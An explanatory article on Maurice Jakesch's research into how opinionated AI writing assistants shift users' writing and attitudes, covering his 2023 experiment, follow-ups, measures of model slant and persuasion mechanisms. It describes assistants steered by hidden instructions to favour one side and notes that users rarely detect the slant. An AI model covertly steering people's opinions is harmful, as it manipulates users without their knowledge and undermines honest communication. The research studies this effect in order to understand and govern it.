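# Maurice Jakesch on how opinionated language models shift users' views

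## Who is Maurice Jakesch, and what does he claim about opinionated language models?

Maurice Jakesch is a computer scientist who studies how AI changes the way people communicate. He is an assistant professor at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar in Germany, where he runs the Computational Social Science Lab. His best-known work is on writing assistants, which suggest the next words of an email or a post. Jakesch claims that when an assistant produces one view on a question more often than others, people who write with it may come to express that view and even to hold it.

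Jakesch began as an electrical engineer at ETH Zurich and later studied philosophy of technology in Munich. He earned a doctorate in information science from Cornell University with a dissertation on the effects and risks of large language models. Bauhaus-Universität Weimar announced his appointment in May 2024. His field, computational social science, applies computer science tools to questions from psychology, sociology, political science and economics. Jakesch mostly builds working prototypes, gives them to people and measures what they do. According to *Computational Social Science*, the web page of his lab at Bauhaus-Universität Weimar, more than 20,000 people have taken part in the lab's studies.

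A language model is a program that continues text. It computes how likely each possible next word is, given the words so far, adds one of the likelier ones and repeats the calculation on the longer text. *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2018) gives the example of someone who has typed "The" in a restaurant review. The program could suggest "best", "worst" or "food", all of which are grammatical. Which one it suggests depends on how often each word came next in the training reviews, so a program trained mainly on reviews by happy customers will suggest "best" more often than "worst", though nobody decided that it should.

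Many writing assistants show these continuations inline, as a few words or a sentence in grey at the cursor, which the writer can accept with a keystroke, ignore or replace. Google's Smart Compose and the predictive text in Microsoft Outlook are examples. Researchers classify them as AI-mediated communication, which Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, define as communication between people in which an AI system acts for one of them by modifying, augmenting or generating messages. The definition covers autocorrect, but Rose-Hulman's *AI-Mediated Communication* (2024), a set of class slides on the paper, points out that it excludes Siri and Alexa, which do not represent another person. The restriction matters for Jakesch's argument because the recipient is a person who takes the words to be the sender's own.

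### Latent persuasion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) call a model opinionated if it produces one view on a question more often than others, whether by design or by accident. "Opinion" here refers only to that frequency and doesn't imply that the model believes anything. They call the influence such a model may have "latent persuasion", in which some views become easier to express than others and people drift towards those views.

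If Jakesch is right, an opinionated language model shifts a writer's views roughly as follows. When the writer pauses while answering a question, the model suggests a sentence, usually one for the favoured side, and the writer has to read it to decide what to do with it. Accepting it takes a keystroke, while arguing the other way means composing the sentence alone or asking for new suggestions until one fits. Over a paragraph, more of the favoured view gets into the text than the writer would have put there unaided. Jakesch's bolder claim is that writing the view down, or merely considering it, leads the writer to believe it a little more than before.

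An assistant's effect on what people write and its effect on what they believe need separate evidence, because people may accept a suggested sentence to save effort without believing it. Jakesch and his co-authors therefore distinguish expressed opinion, which independent judges assess by reading the text, from attitude, which the writer reports in a survey.

Before turning to writing assistants, Jakesch studied an older kind of influence. With Garimella, Eckles and Naaman, Jakesch joined 600 WhatsApp groups that supported the Bharatiya Janata Party in India's 2019 general election. They found 75 campaigns in which organisers circulated lists of pre-written tweets for volunteers to post together, so as to push a hashtag into Twitter's trending topics. Organisers had chosen and written these messages for an audience in advance, and a researcher who got into the right groups could read them.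 With an opinionated language model, there may be no such list to find, because the model generates each sentence to fit what a particular writer has just typed.

Jakesch and his co-authors also compare latent persuasion to the nudge, the behavioural economists' term for a design that steers people by making one option more convenient, such as a form with a box already ticked. They see latent persuasion as extending this idea from behaviour to opinion, because the model makes some views more convenient to express. They add that the design of a nudge is visible, whereas a model's slant may not be. This contrast is slightly overstated, since many people never notice a default either, but anyone who suspects a form can look at it and see the ticked box. A single suggestion in favour of a policy looks reasonable, and the slant shows only when someone collects many suggestions and counts how many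 favour it.

Latent persuasion can be deliberate. Jakesch and colleagues expect that commercial and political groups may want to use opinionated models to promote a product or policy, and that the companies running the assistants may sell them the opportunity. They also mention beneficial uses, such as calming hostile debates or countering harmful false beliefs. Whether the slant is deliberate or accidental, the influence passes through the user's own writing.

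The accidental case worries Jakesch for a different reason: nobody may know about it. A model picks up its leanings from its training data, and they can vary with the user, the product and the context, so even the people who built the system may not understand them. One small audit that he and his co-authors cite suggested that GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, matched dominant US values better than those of other cultures.

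Millions of people may also take suggestions from the same model repeatedly. That number has grown since Jakesch and his co-authors wrote. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) puts the number of people who use AI to draft and refine text in the hundreds of millions. Their writing reaches people who never used the assistant. Developers will also train later models on some of it, which would make the favoured view more common in the training data and the next model even more slanted.

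That last loop is conjecture. An experiment in which people use an assistant once cannot show whether a slant grows from one generation of models to the next, and developers might interrupt the loop by filtering their training data. Jakesch and his co-authors also concede that most models in everyday use will lean less strongly and less consistently than one researchers have set up to argue a side. All of these worries, including the loop, depend on the model having some effect on the individual writer.

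### Whose opinions should a model produce?

Jakesch argues that developers should monitor the opinions built into their models and engineer them more carefully. When he and his co-authors wrote, early tools existed for catching discriminatory or offensive output, but nothing comparable existed for opinions on subjects such as vegetarianism or the next president. They think the question of which opinions a well-designed model ought to generate belongs in "a broader democratic discourse". Jakesch was more cautious when he told Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, that the more deeply society embeds these systems, the more careful it might want to be about "governing the values, priorities and opinions built into them".

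Monitoring can show how often a model produces a view, but it can't settle the hard question of how often the model should. A model could give each side equal time, mirror public opinion, or suggest nothing on contested questions, and somebody would have grounds to call each of these a slant.

A survey Jakesch ran during his doctorate gives one reason to hesitate before leaving that to the people who build the models. In *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI*, Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues (2022) surveyed 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers (people who do small paid tasks online, often labelling data for AI systems) and 175 AI practitioners. After removing everyone who had failed more than one attention check, they analysed answers from 516, 607 and 140 people respectively. Participants picked the five most important of 12 values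 for AI systems. They then rated values in concrete settings, such as a clinic predicting disease or a streaming service recommending films, and said which value should take priority when two conflict.

In the representative sample, 76% put safety among the five values they chose, and more than 60% chose performance, privacy and accountability. The crowdworkers answered much like the general public. Practitioners chose fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often. They also rated the values as less important on average. They could pick fairness more often while giving lower ratings overall because the choice of five shows only how a person ranks the values against each other.

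When values conflicted, the groups agreed on putting safety before autonomy or transparency, and privacy before performance. They disagreed about fairness versus performance, where the representative sample split almost evenly and practitioners leaned further towards fairness. About 52% of the practitioners called themselves liberal-leaning, against 26% of the representative sample, and Jakesch and his co-authors estimate that this difference explains about 27% of the practitioners' different evaluation of fairness. Women and black respondents rated most of the values higher than other groups did, and both made up a smaller share of the practitioners. The researchers were surprised that people who reported experiences of discrimination did not rate fairness higher than others did.

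The practitioner figures may not represent the profession as a whole, because 156 of the 175 practitioners answered an open call on Twitter and the other 19 came through mailing lists at one large technology company. The survey also recorded what people chose but not how they decided, a gap that *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a later interview study of practitioners, set out to fill. And because the survey concerned systems that predict loan repayments or disease, not systems that write, it applies to opinionated language models by analogy. If developers and the public rank broad values differently, they may also differ on what counts as a balanced answer.

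Jakesch and colleagues propose that guidelines could ask practitioners to justify choices that go against commonly held preferences. They do not conclude that the majority should decide, because they insist that no "ought" follows from an "is". In a plain-language summary of the survey, Jakesch (2023) expects that consulting people outside the West would reveal even starker disagreement.

### Two related experiments on steering what people write

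The idea that suggestions can steer a text is older than the current assistants. Arnold and colleagues first tested whether an ordinary phrase-prediction program would be slanted without anyone intending it. They trained one on Yelp restaurant reviews, using equal numbers at each star rating so that positive reviews would not dominate. Crowdworkers then compared the program's phrases with what reviewers had written at the same point. At the start of a sentence, they judged the program's phrase more positive in 164 of 263 cases. The suggestions were slanted despite the balanced ratings, perhaps because even one-star reviews contain friendly phrases.

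Next, 38 people each wrote four restaurant reviews on their phones. The keyboard suggested phrases skewed towards praise for two reviews and towards criticism for the other two. Raters scored the positive content of each sentence from 0 to 2, and it averaged 1.22 with the praising keyboard and 0.98 with the critical one. That gap is about three quarters of the difference associated with an extra star for the restaurant. Negative content did not differ significantly, but this may be weak evidence of no effect, because the "critical" keyboard still leaned positive on average.

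Arnold and colleagues also had participants rate the restaurants again after writing. Ratings rose by 0.27 stars after using the keyboard that suggested praise and by 0.1 after using the one that suggested criticism, a difference too small to distinguish from chance with so few people. The suggestions changed what participants wrote, but it remained unclear whether they also changed participants' opinions of the restaurants.

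Jakesch co-authored a study of a subtler kind of steering, in which the assistant favours a topic without taking a side. For *AI Writing Assistants Influence Topic Choice in Self-Presentation* (2023), Poddar, Sinha and colleagues recruited 200 people to introduce themselves to potential guests on a hospitality platform and analysed 192 of the texts. They had trained three versions of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, on sentences from Airbnb host profiles, so that each tended to suggest one topic. Participants did not know which version they had.

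| Average words written about | Interests model | Work model | Hospitality model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbies and interests | 19.6 | 7.3 | 10.2 |
| Work and education | 5.6 | 14.3 | 6.2 |
| Hospitality and guests | 37.5 | 28.8 | 40.7 |

People wrote most about whatever their model favoured, though the gaps were smaller for hospitality, probably because everyone writing to future guests talks about hosting anyway. In a regression that controlled for how many suggested words each person accepted, Poddar and colleagues found that people with the interests model still wrote about ten more words on their interests than people with the work model. This suggests that merely reading a suggestion can influence what people write about, even if they don't accept it. The evidence is moderate because the two researchers who sorted the sentences by topic knew which model each participant had used, and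 people who accept few suggestions may differ from those who accept many.

Poddar and colleagues raise the possibility that describing oneself differently changes how one sees oneself, but they did not measure it. Everyone in both experiments wrote with an assistant, so the comparisons are between different slants, not with unaided writing. Neither experiment involved a disputed public question. Jakesch's 2023 co-writing experiment added one, along with a group that wrote without an assistant.

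## Does writing with an opinionated model change what people write and think?

In an experiment Jakesch and colleagues published in 2023, writing with an opinionated model changed people's beliefs, and it changed their writing more than twice as much. The researchers recruited 1,506 adults in the United States through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each participant saw a mock Reddit discussion and had to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. The researchers chose this question because it is politically relevant but not so heated that people refuse to think about it.

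Jakesch and his colleagues randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 507 people in the control group wrote without help. Another 508 wrote with an assistant steered to suggest that social media is good for society (the positive group), and 491 wrote with one steered to suggest that it is bad (the critical group).

When a participant with an assistant stopped typing for three quarters of a second, the editor requested a continuation from text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The suggestion appeared inline, letter by letter, at a pace meant to resemble a co-author typing, and participants could accept it word by word.

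The researchers slanted the model's suggestions with hidden instructions. Before sending a participant's text to GPT-3, the software added a line asking for an explanation of why social media is good (or bad) for society. When participants argued firmly for the other side, the model still continued in their direction, so the researchers added a second instruction just before the participant's latest sentence, asking for one more sentence on the favoured side. In a sample of the resulting suggestions, raters judged that 86% of the complete sentences supported the intended view, compared with 62% when the model only finished a sentence the participant had begun.

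### What people wrote

A separate group of 500 judges labelled each of the 9,223 sentences in the posts as calling social media good, bad, both or neither. When more than one judge labelled a sentence, they agreed 84% of the time. After writing, the participants answered a survey that included the question "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?"

| | Critical group | Control group | Positive group |
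|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences calling social media good | 18% | 28% | 45% |
| Sentences calling social media bad | 53% | 36% | 25% |
| Participants who said it is good | 26% | 35% | 45% |
| Participants who said it is not good | 41% | 33% | 25% |

Jakesch and colleagues write that the positive group was 2.04 times more likely than the control group to argue that social media is good, and that the critical group was 2.0 times more likely to argue that it is bad. These figures are easy to mistake for ratios of percentages. In the control group, 28% argued that social media is good, and 2.04 times that would be about 57%, but the positive group reached only 45%.

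The figures come from a logistic regression, a statistical method that normally compares odds. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For a favourable sentence in the control group, they are 28/72, or 0.39. Multiplying by 2.04 gives odds of 0.79, which convert to 44% (0.79/1.79), within a point of the observed share. The same calculation for critical sentences takes the control group's 36% to 53%, which matches the critical group exactly. So 2.04 is an odds ratio, and the positive group wrote favourable sentences about 1.6 times as often as the control group.

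The share of critical sentences in the control group is 38% in the paper's text but 36% in its chart. The chart is probably right, since the four percentages in the text add up to 105%.

To measure the overall shift, Jakesch and colleagues scored each sentence as 1 if it called social media good, −1 if bad and 0 otherwise. Each assisted group differed from the control group by about 0.29 on this scale, which is half the standard deviation of 0.58 (d = 0.5). They call this effect size large, though by the usual convention it is medium.

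The suggestions changed how favourable people's posts were, but the posts kept a similar structure. Control participants tended to open with two favourable points, then make two critical ones and end on a critical note. Participants in both assisted groups also became more critical as they wrote, but from the first sentence onwards their posts were more favourable or more critical than the control group's, depending on which assistant they used.

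### What people said they believed

The survey answers moved in the same direction as the writing, but by a smaller amount. In the positive group, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). The critical group moved the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Both effects are small, and neither is likely to be due to chance. About a third of each group gave a neutral answer, so the net change was between "yes" and "no".

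The study had no group that wrote with a balanced assistant, so comparing the assisted groups with the control group mixes the effect of the slant with the effect of having any assistant at all. Comparing the two assisted groups with each other avoids this problem, because they used the same software with opposite instructions. In the positive group, 45% thought social media was good for society, compared with 26% in the critical group, and only the slant can account for that difference.

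### Convenience and guessing the purpose

Participants earned a fixed $1.50, which gave them a reason to accept suggestions and finish sooner, but they accepted only 11.5% of their sentences whole. They wrote 63% themselves and the remaining quarter jointly with the model, typically by starting a sentence and letting the model complete it. About one in four participants accepted no suggestions, while for one in ten the model wrote more than three quarters of the post.

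Jakesch and colleagues also found that the model shifted the opinions expressed by fast writers more than those of slow writers. The shift was 0.38 points on the scale from −1 to 1 among people who finished in under 160 seconds, and 0.20 (d = 0.34) among those who took four to six minutes. The researchers conclude that convenience contributed to the effect but doesn't fully explain it.

This comparison is weaker than it looks because writing time was measured after people were assigned to a group, and the assistant may have affected it. People who accept many suggestions may finish quickly, leaving more people who resisted the model among the slow writers. Others may be slow because they read every suggestion carefully. Slow writers with an assistant may therefore differ from slow writers without one in ways that random assignment doesn't balance.

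The survey is a better reason to doubt that convenience explains everything. Accepting a suggestion saves typing, so convenience alone might explain the change in the posts. But it can't explain why people's survey answers moved too, because answering "yes" takes no less effort than answering "no".

Participants might instead have guessed what the researchers were looking for and answered accordingly. The researchers tried to prevent this by not asking the main question right after the writing task. When they asked participants what the study was about, most thought it concerned opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants. Only about 14% said it might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

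That share is small, but the effect is also small enough that these participants could explain most of it in an extreme case. If 14% of the positive group guessed the purpose and all of them said "yes" to please the researchers, while everyone else answered like the control group, the share saying "yes" would rise from 35% to 44%, almost the observed result. But it is unlikely that every one of them worked out which answer the researchers expected and then gave it. Guessing could have added to the effect but probably didn't produce most of it.

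### Did people notice the slant?

Most participants did not report noticing the model's slant. When asked whether its suggestions were "balanced and reasonable", only 10% of those whose view matched the model's disagreed. Among those whose view it contradicted, 30% disagreed and 52% agreed. Participants also tended to think the assistant was knowledgeable, including 66% of those whose view it contradicted.

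People were similarly reluctant to say that the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument. About a third of those who shared the model's view said so, compared with a fifth of those who did not. These answers fit Jakesch's concern that latent persuasion may go unnoticed, but the first question is a poor test of it. It covers two things at once, so someone who noticed that the suggestions supported only one side but found them reasonable might well have agreed.

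Another problem with dividing participants by whether the model matched their view is that the researchers asked about prior opinions only after the task. They didn't ask beforehand because people who have just stated a view may feel committed to it. But the assistant apparently shifted even participants' recollections of their earlier views, by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for current opinions. Someone the model had persuaded might remember having agreed with it all along, and the researchers would then count that person among those who shared its view.

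This makes the gap between 10% and 30% uncertain, and it means the experiment can't show whether the model changed opponents' minds, persuaded undecided people or strengthened existing views. The main finding still stands because the comparison between the randomly assigned groups doesn't depend on these recollections.

### From one session to everyday use

The experiment tested one topic, in one session of about six minutes, with a model the researchers had deliberately made one-sided. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that the effect might differ where people hold entrenched views. Follow-up experiments published in 2026 tested other topics. Six in ten of the 2023 participants leaned liberal and 57% had at least a bachelor's degree, so they were not a cross-section of the country.

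The researchers also did not measure attitudes again later. They did contact participants afterwards to explain the experiment and share a nonpartisan overview of the pros and cons of social media. In their discussion of the study's ethics, they describe the opinion shift as "likely transient, inconsequential" and no greater than those people ordinarily encounter in advertising.

Jakesch and his coauthors respond to the worry that one session is a poor guide to real use by arguing that the effects of repeated use could add up, so the experiment may understate what even a weakly opinionated model could do. This could happen even if each shift is temporary, provided that people return to the assistant before the last effect has faded. But repeated use might also teach people to ignore the suggestions, or the effect might level off after a few sessions. Data from a single session can't show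 which of these would happen. The argument also holds only if the assistants people use lean in a consistent direction.

### How far do deployed models lean?

The best-known attempt to measure this for writing tasks is by Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *IssueBench*. They turned real requests to chatbots into 3,916 templates, such as "write a blog about", that could be combined with any of 212 political issues. They then ran eight models that were current in late 2024 on a large sample of these requests. Another model classified each answer as entirely or mostly for, neutral, mostly or entirely against, or a refusal. They counted a model as having a clear stance on an issue if at least half of its answers fell into one category. Every model had a clear stance on at least 70% of the issues.

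A consistently neutral model also has a "clear stance" under this definition, so a clear stance is not necessarily a sign of bias. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini had a clear stance on 180 issues, and on 69 of these it was neutral. The other 111 include subjects such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, where hardly anyone would want balance. But the model also wrote consistently in favour of one side on some contested issues, supporting reduced carbon emissions and gender-inclusive language. On 20 issues for which Röttger and colleagues had data on US voters, all the models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans overall.

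"The impact of social media on society", the question Jakesch's participants discussed, was among the five issues on which GPT-4o-mini, a later OpenAI model, was most consistently neutral. It mostly took no side unless told to. The 2023 result shows how a slanted assistant can influence people on that question, but it doesn't establish the effect of an ordinary one.

Newer models differ more from one another. In July and August 2026, ahead of Sweden's election, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues gave six models writing tasks on 107 policy proposals (*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, 2026). The share of proposals on which a model had a clear tendency ranged from 46% to 79%. OpenAI's model had a clear tendency on the most proposals, 84, but on 77 of those the tendency was neutral. Grok 4.3, from Elon Musk's xAI, wrote only supportive text for most requests on 50 proposals.

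Some of that support probably comes from how the researchers phrased the requests. Their example of a neutral request is to write an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", and an assistant that follows this instruction will argue for the euro. No model consistently opposed any proposal, and Bruinsma and colleagues caution that the wording and choice of proposals may explain this. They also note that support for a proposal is not a left-wing or right-wing lean, because the proposals point in different political directions.

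Chalkidis (2026), in *Templated or fully synthetic?*, tested how much the phrasing of a request affects a model's answer. He compared fill-in-the-blank requests with requests an AI model wrote to imitate real users. Human raters found the imitations about as realistic as real requests. He scored the answers from −2 to 2, with 0 as neutral. When the user took no side, GPT 5.4 mini's answers were on average 0.48 points from neutral with the templates but only 0.07 with the realistic requests. For writing tasks about climate change, the distance fell from 1.56 to 0.06. The template had mentioned "the appropriate policy response", which apparently led the model to treat the problem as serious.

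This is a strong reason not to take the headline percentages at face value, although Chalkidis covered only six topics and two models. The problem may be milder in IssueBench, where the neutral version of an issue is often just its name, such as "capitalism". Chalkidis's findings also don't show that users see current models as balanced. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), people rated AI answers on contested issues, and the models' default answers leaned liberal overall, though this varied by issue.

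An ordinary assistant may also draw people towards having no opinion. In an experiment reported in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), participants wrote essays on whether money leads to happiness. The share of essays that stayed neutral was 68.9% higher in relative terms among participants who relied heavily on a language model than among those who wrote without one, though the comparison involved only about 70 people. Jakesch's experiment couldn't have detected an effect like this because both of its assistants took a side.

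All these tests concern models that write or rewrite whole texts on request. An inline assistant starts from what the writer has already typed, so its slant should weaken once the writer has taken a position. When participants argued firmly against the view in GPT-3's first hidden instruction, its suggestions took their side, so Jakesch and colleagues had to add a second instruction to keep the suggestions slanted. An ordinary inline assistant has no such instruction. If it leans, it probably does so most at the start of a text, or when the writer has yet to take a side.

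The 2023 experiment is therefore better evidence about deliberate influence than about accidental slant. Few deployed models are likely to be as one-sided by default as Jakesch's, but a company that wanted such an assistant could make one with two short instructions that users would never see.

### Comparison with chatbots that set out to persuade

In a much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK and 19 language models, covering 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to persuade people to adopt a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average.

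Hackenburg and colleagues found that the conversations raised agreement by an average of 9.4 points across the conditions they tested, compared with no persuasive conversation. They estimate that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would raise it by 15.9 points. Reading a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 instead raised agreement by 6.1 or 6.9 points.

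The 9.4 points measure how far the average answer moved along a scale, while the rise from 35% to 45% in Jakesch's positive group measures how many more people chose "yes". Their similar size therefore doesn't show that a writing assistant is as persuasive as a chatbot. If everyone moved from 20 to 29 on the scale, the average would rise by nine points without anyone coming to agree. Ten people in a hundred could also switch from "neutral" to "yes" after only a slight change of mind.

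Converting the chatbot result of 9.4 points into an effect size would require the standard deviation of the answers. A standard deviation of 30 points would give d = 0.31, and 20 points would give d = 0.47. Either would be larger than Jakesch's 0.22, but the chatbot conversation was designed to change someone's mind, while Jakesch's participants saw suggestions as they wrote their own post. The studies also used different issues, countries and models.

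The chatbot study is more useful on how long such effects can last. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. A single encounter with an AI system can therefore have a lasting influence, so Jakesch's guess that his participants' shift was transient needs testing. The result may not carry over to writing assistants, because people may remember more from discussing evidence for nine minutes than from accepting a few suggested phrases.

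Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would hold long, demanding political conversations with a chatbot outside a paid study. This obstacle doesn't apply to writing assistants, because their suggestions appear while people are writing something they wanted to write anyway.

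## Does the effect hold on other topics, why does it happen, and do warnings stop it?

Slanted writing assistants also shift attitudes on more divisive questions than whether social media is good for society. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral candidate at Cornell University, led two experiments with Jakesch and colleagues in which 2,582 people wrote about public issues, some with an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side (*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, 2026). In a survey afterwards, people who had used the assistant gave answers closer to that side.

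### Two experiments on five topics

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about standardised tests in education. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant, based on GPT-3.5, that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favour of the tests. A third group had no assistant but first read a list of the AI's arguments. Afterwards everyone answered a survey that included unrelated topics to disguise the study's purpose. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* that people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote alone. Reading the list had a weaker effect.

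The shift of nearly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5 was probably a larger effect than Jakesch's 2023 experiment found for attitudes to social media (d = 0.22 and 0.19). The standard deviation on such a scale can't be much more than two points, which happens when half the people answer 1 and half answer 5, so the shift is at least about d = 0.2. Real answers are usually less divided than that, which would make the effect larger.

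In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant, now based on GPT-4, leaned liberal on some of these topics and conservative on others. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes a participant who typed "In my view" and received a suggestion that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

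The researchers had asked these participants for their opinions weeks earlier, which fixes a weakness of the 2023 experiment, where participants were asked about their prior opinions only afterwards. Participants with the assistant moved towards the side it favoured, while those who wrote alone did not shift, so neither writing an essay nor the passing of a few weeks can explain the change. The slant also differed between topics, so the result can't come from a general tendency of writing assistants to make people more liberal or more conservative.

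As in 2023, most people did not report noticing anything wrong. About three quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. Both experiments measured only the short-term effect, so they don't show how long it lasts.

### Why would attitudes shift?

The suggestions may influence writers by offering arguments they hadn't thought of. Jakesch and colleagues call this informational influence, and in 2023 they doubted that it fully explained their results. They reasoned that if the arguments had gradually won people over, the posts would have drifted further towards the model's side as they went on, but the posts were slanted from the first sentence.

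This is weak evidence against informational influence, because it concerns what people wrote, not what they believed. Someone who accepts a slanted suggestion at the start has a slanted first sentence, whether or not the argument convinced them. Participants' attitudes could still have changed gradually, since the researchers measured them only at the end.

The list of arguments in the 2026 experiment is a better test. People who read it saw the AI's arguments but changed their views less than people who had the assistant, which suggests that information alone doesn't produce the whole effect. But the two groups may not have taken in the arguments equally well. A list is easy to skim before getting on with a paid task, whereas an inline suggestion appears just when the writer is wondering what to say next. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude only that the influence comes partly from people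 incorporating the biased views into their own writing.

People might also be responding to social pressure. They might go along with the assistant as they would with a human co-author, to be agreeable or because it seems to know more than they do. In the 2023 study, 84% of participants whose view matched the model's said it was knowledgeable and had expertise. Social pressure could affect people from the first sentence and might well be stronger from a co-author than from a list, so it is compatible with both results. But Jakesch and colleagues had presented the assistant as a tool, and participants' comments gave no sign that they felt obliged to comply. People who go along with someone to be agreeable also often keep their own opinion, so social pressure would explain the posts better than the survey answers.

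Jakesch and colleagues favour a behavioural explanation, in which the assistant changes what people do as they write, and this in turn changes what they think. According to self-perception theory, people without a firm opinion infer it partly from their own behaviour. Someone who has just written a paragraph in favour of standardised tests may conclude that they must be in favour of them. Williams-Ceci described two variants to Dolan:

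- **Cognitive dissonance:** people feel uncomfortable when what they wrote conflicts with what they believe, so they adjust the belief.
- **Biased scanning:** writing for one side brings that side's arguments to mind, and they are still easy to recall when the survey asks for an opinion.

All three versions can explain why an assistant that gets its arguments into people's essays has more effect than a list, and all three are compatible with a slant from the first sentence, so neither result helps choose between them. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism.

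Research on essays written without AI helps a little. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic type of dissonance experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. Some participants wrote an essay against their own view after a reminder that taking part was voluntary. Others wrote one because they were told to, and a third group wrote about something neutral. Dissonance theory predicts that people who feel they chose to write the essay will change their minds more, because the others can blame the instructions. The researchers modelled their study on an earlier experiment that had found a huge effect (d = 2.40) but had only ten people per group.

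In the replication, the reminder made no significant difference, but people who had argued against their own view ended up with different attitudes from those who had written the neutral essay. Writing for a side can therefore shift attitudes, but dissonance may not be the reason. Self-perception also has trouble explaining the result, since people have little reason to infer their opinion from an essay they had to write. Biased scanning fits best because it doesn't depend on a feeling of choice. This argument is tentative, because the reminder may not have changed how free people felt, and because people with a writing assistant choose for themselves which side to argue.

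### People who accepted no suggestions

About 30% of the people with an assistant in the first 2026 experiment accepted none of its suggestions, and their attitudes shifted too. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that seeing the suggestions may be enough to shift attitudes. If so, that would also favour biased scanning over self-perception and dissonance, because people who accept no suggestions have less slanted writing to draw conclusions from or feel uncomfortable about.

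The finding is only suggestive because, like the slow writers in 2023, these people selected themselves after the suggestions had started to appear. Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2021), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, explain the problem with an imaginary trial of a civics class meant to get more people to vote. If researchers look only at students who have little interest in politics after the trial, those who took the class are the ones who stayed uninterested despite it, while those who didn't take it include some whom the class would have interested. The two sets of students were different to begin with, so the class could appear to reduce voting even if it had no such effect.

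In the standardised testing experiment, people who rejected every suggestion probably included many opponents of the tests. Comparing them with the whole control group would make the assistant's effect look smaller. But those who rejected every suggestion may also have included supporters who already had their own arguments, which would make the effect look larger. Researchers can't fix this by picking similar people from the control group, because nobody there had suggestions to reject.

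Knowing people's earlier opinions, as in the second experiment, helps account for differences in their starting views but not in how easily they change their minds. A cleaner test would be to randomly give some people suggestions they can read but can't insert.

Reading the AI's suggestions might change what people write in their own words, even if they accept none of them. They may still paraphrase the AI's argument or reply to it.

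### Reactive writing

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, studied what writers do when a suggestion appears. Jakesch was one of the co-authors. They asked 19 people to write about social media with an assistant slanted for or against it, and then interviewed them while playing back a recording of the session. The researchers concluded that many participants were doing "reactive writing", which means judging and elaborating the AI's suggestions instead of starting from their own ideas. They divide it into three steps:

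1. **Attention capture:** a suggestion appears while the writer is pausing to think, and the writer reads it instead.
2. **Agreement-governed inclusion:** the writer decides whether to use the suggestion mainly by asking whether they agree with it, even if it isn't what they had meant to say.
3. **Post-hoc personalisation:** the writer adapts the suggestion, for example by rewording it or adding a personal experience.

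One participant, P7, went through all three. P7 had planned to write about using social media to meet people with similar interests and learn from them. When P7 started typing, the assistant suggested similar but more generic text. P7 accepted two sentences, explaining that they "didn't contradict what I was going to say", and then added personal experience to make them more specific.

P7 also deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", because P7 doubted whether the positives outweigh the negatives. Bhat and colleagues think this qualified the claim, but the remaining words are, if anything, blunter. When the interviewer asked whether the AI had influenced the writing, P7 said no, because P7 had chosen not to use some of the suggestions.

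P7 already had a favourable view, but the assistant led other participants further from what they had planned to write. P15 had meant to write mostly about the positives but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because they "weren't wrong". P5 disliked the assistant's praise of social media and wanted to argue against it, which still meant writing about a point the assistant had raised.

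These interviews show how suggestions can redirect a writer but not how often they do, so Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs from 1,291 of the 1,506 sessions in the 2023 experiment. They left out incomplete records and sessions with unusually long or short writing times or pauses. These exclusions removed about 9% of the control group but 17% of the people with an assistant, so random assignment gives less protection against bias in comparisons between the remaining sessions.

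People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but spent only about 7.5% less time writing, roughly 249 seconds compared with 269. The 31% is higher than the 11.5% of sentences they accepted whole because it includes suggestions that completed a sentence they had started. Suggestions were on screen for about 110 seconds per session. Bhat and colleagues estimate that the control group's pauses would have triggered only 72 seconds of suggestions. They infer that people with an assistant spent at least the difference, about 40 seconds, evaluating suggestions.

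The researchers then used a language model to sort the suggestions and the participants' text into 20 topics, such as loneliness or connecting with family. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic made the odds that a participant's post covered it 3.97 times as high. When the researchers counted only text that participants typed themselves, the odds ratio was 1.65. If 20% of people would write about a topic without a suggestion, an odds ratio of 3.97 would raise that to 50%, and one of 1.65 to 29%.

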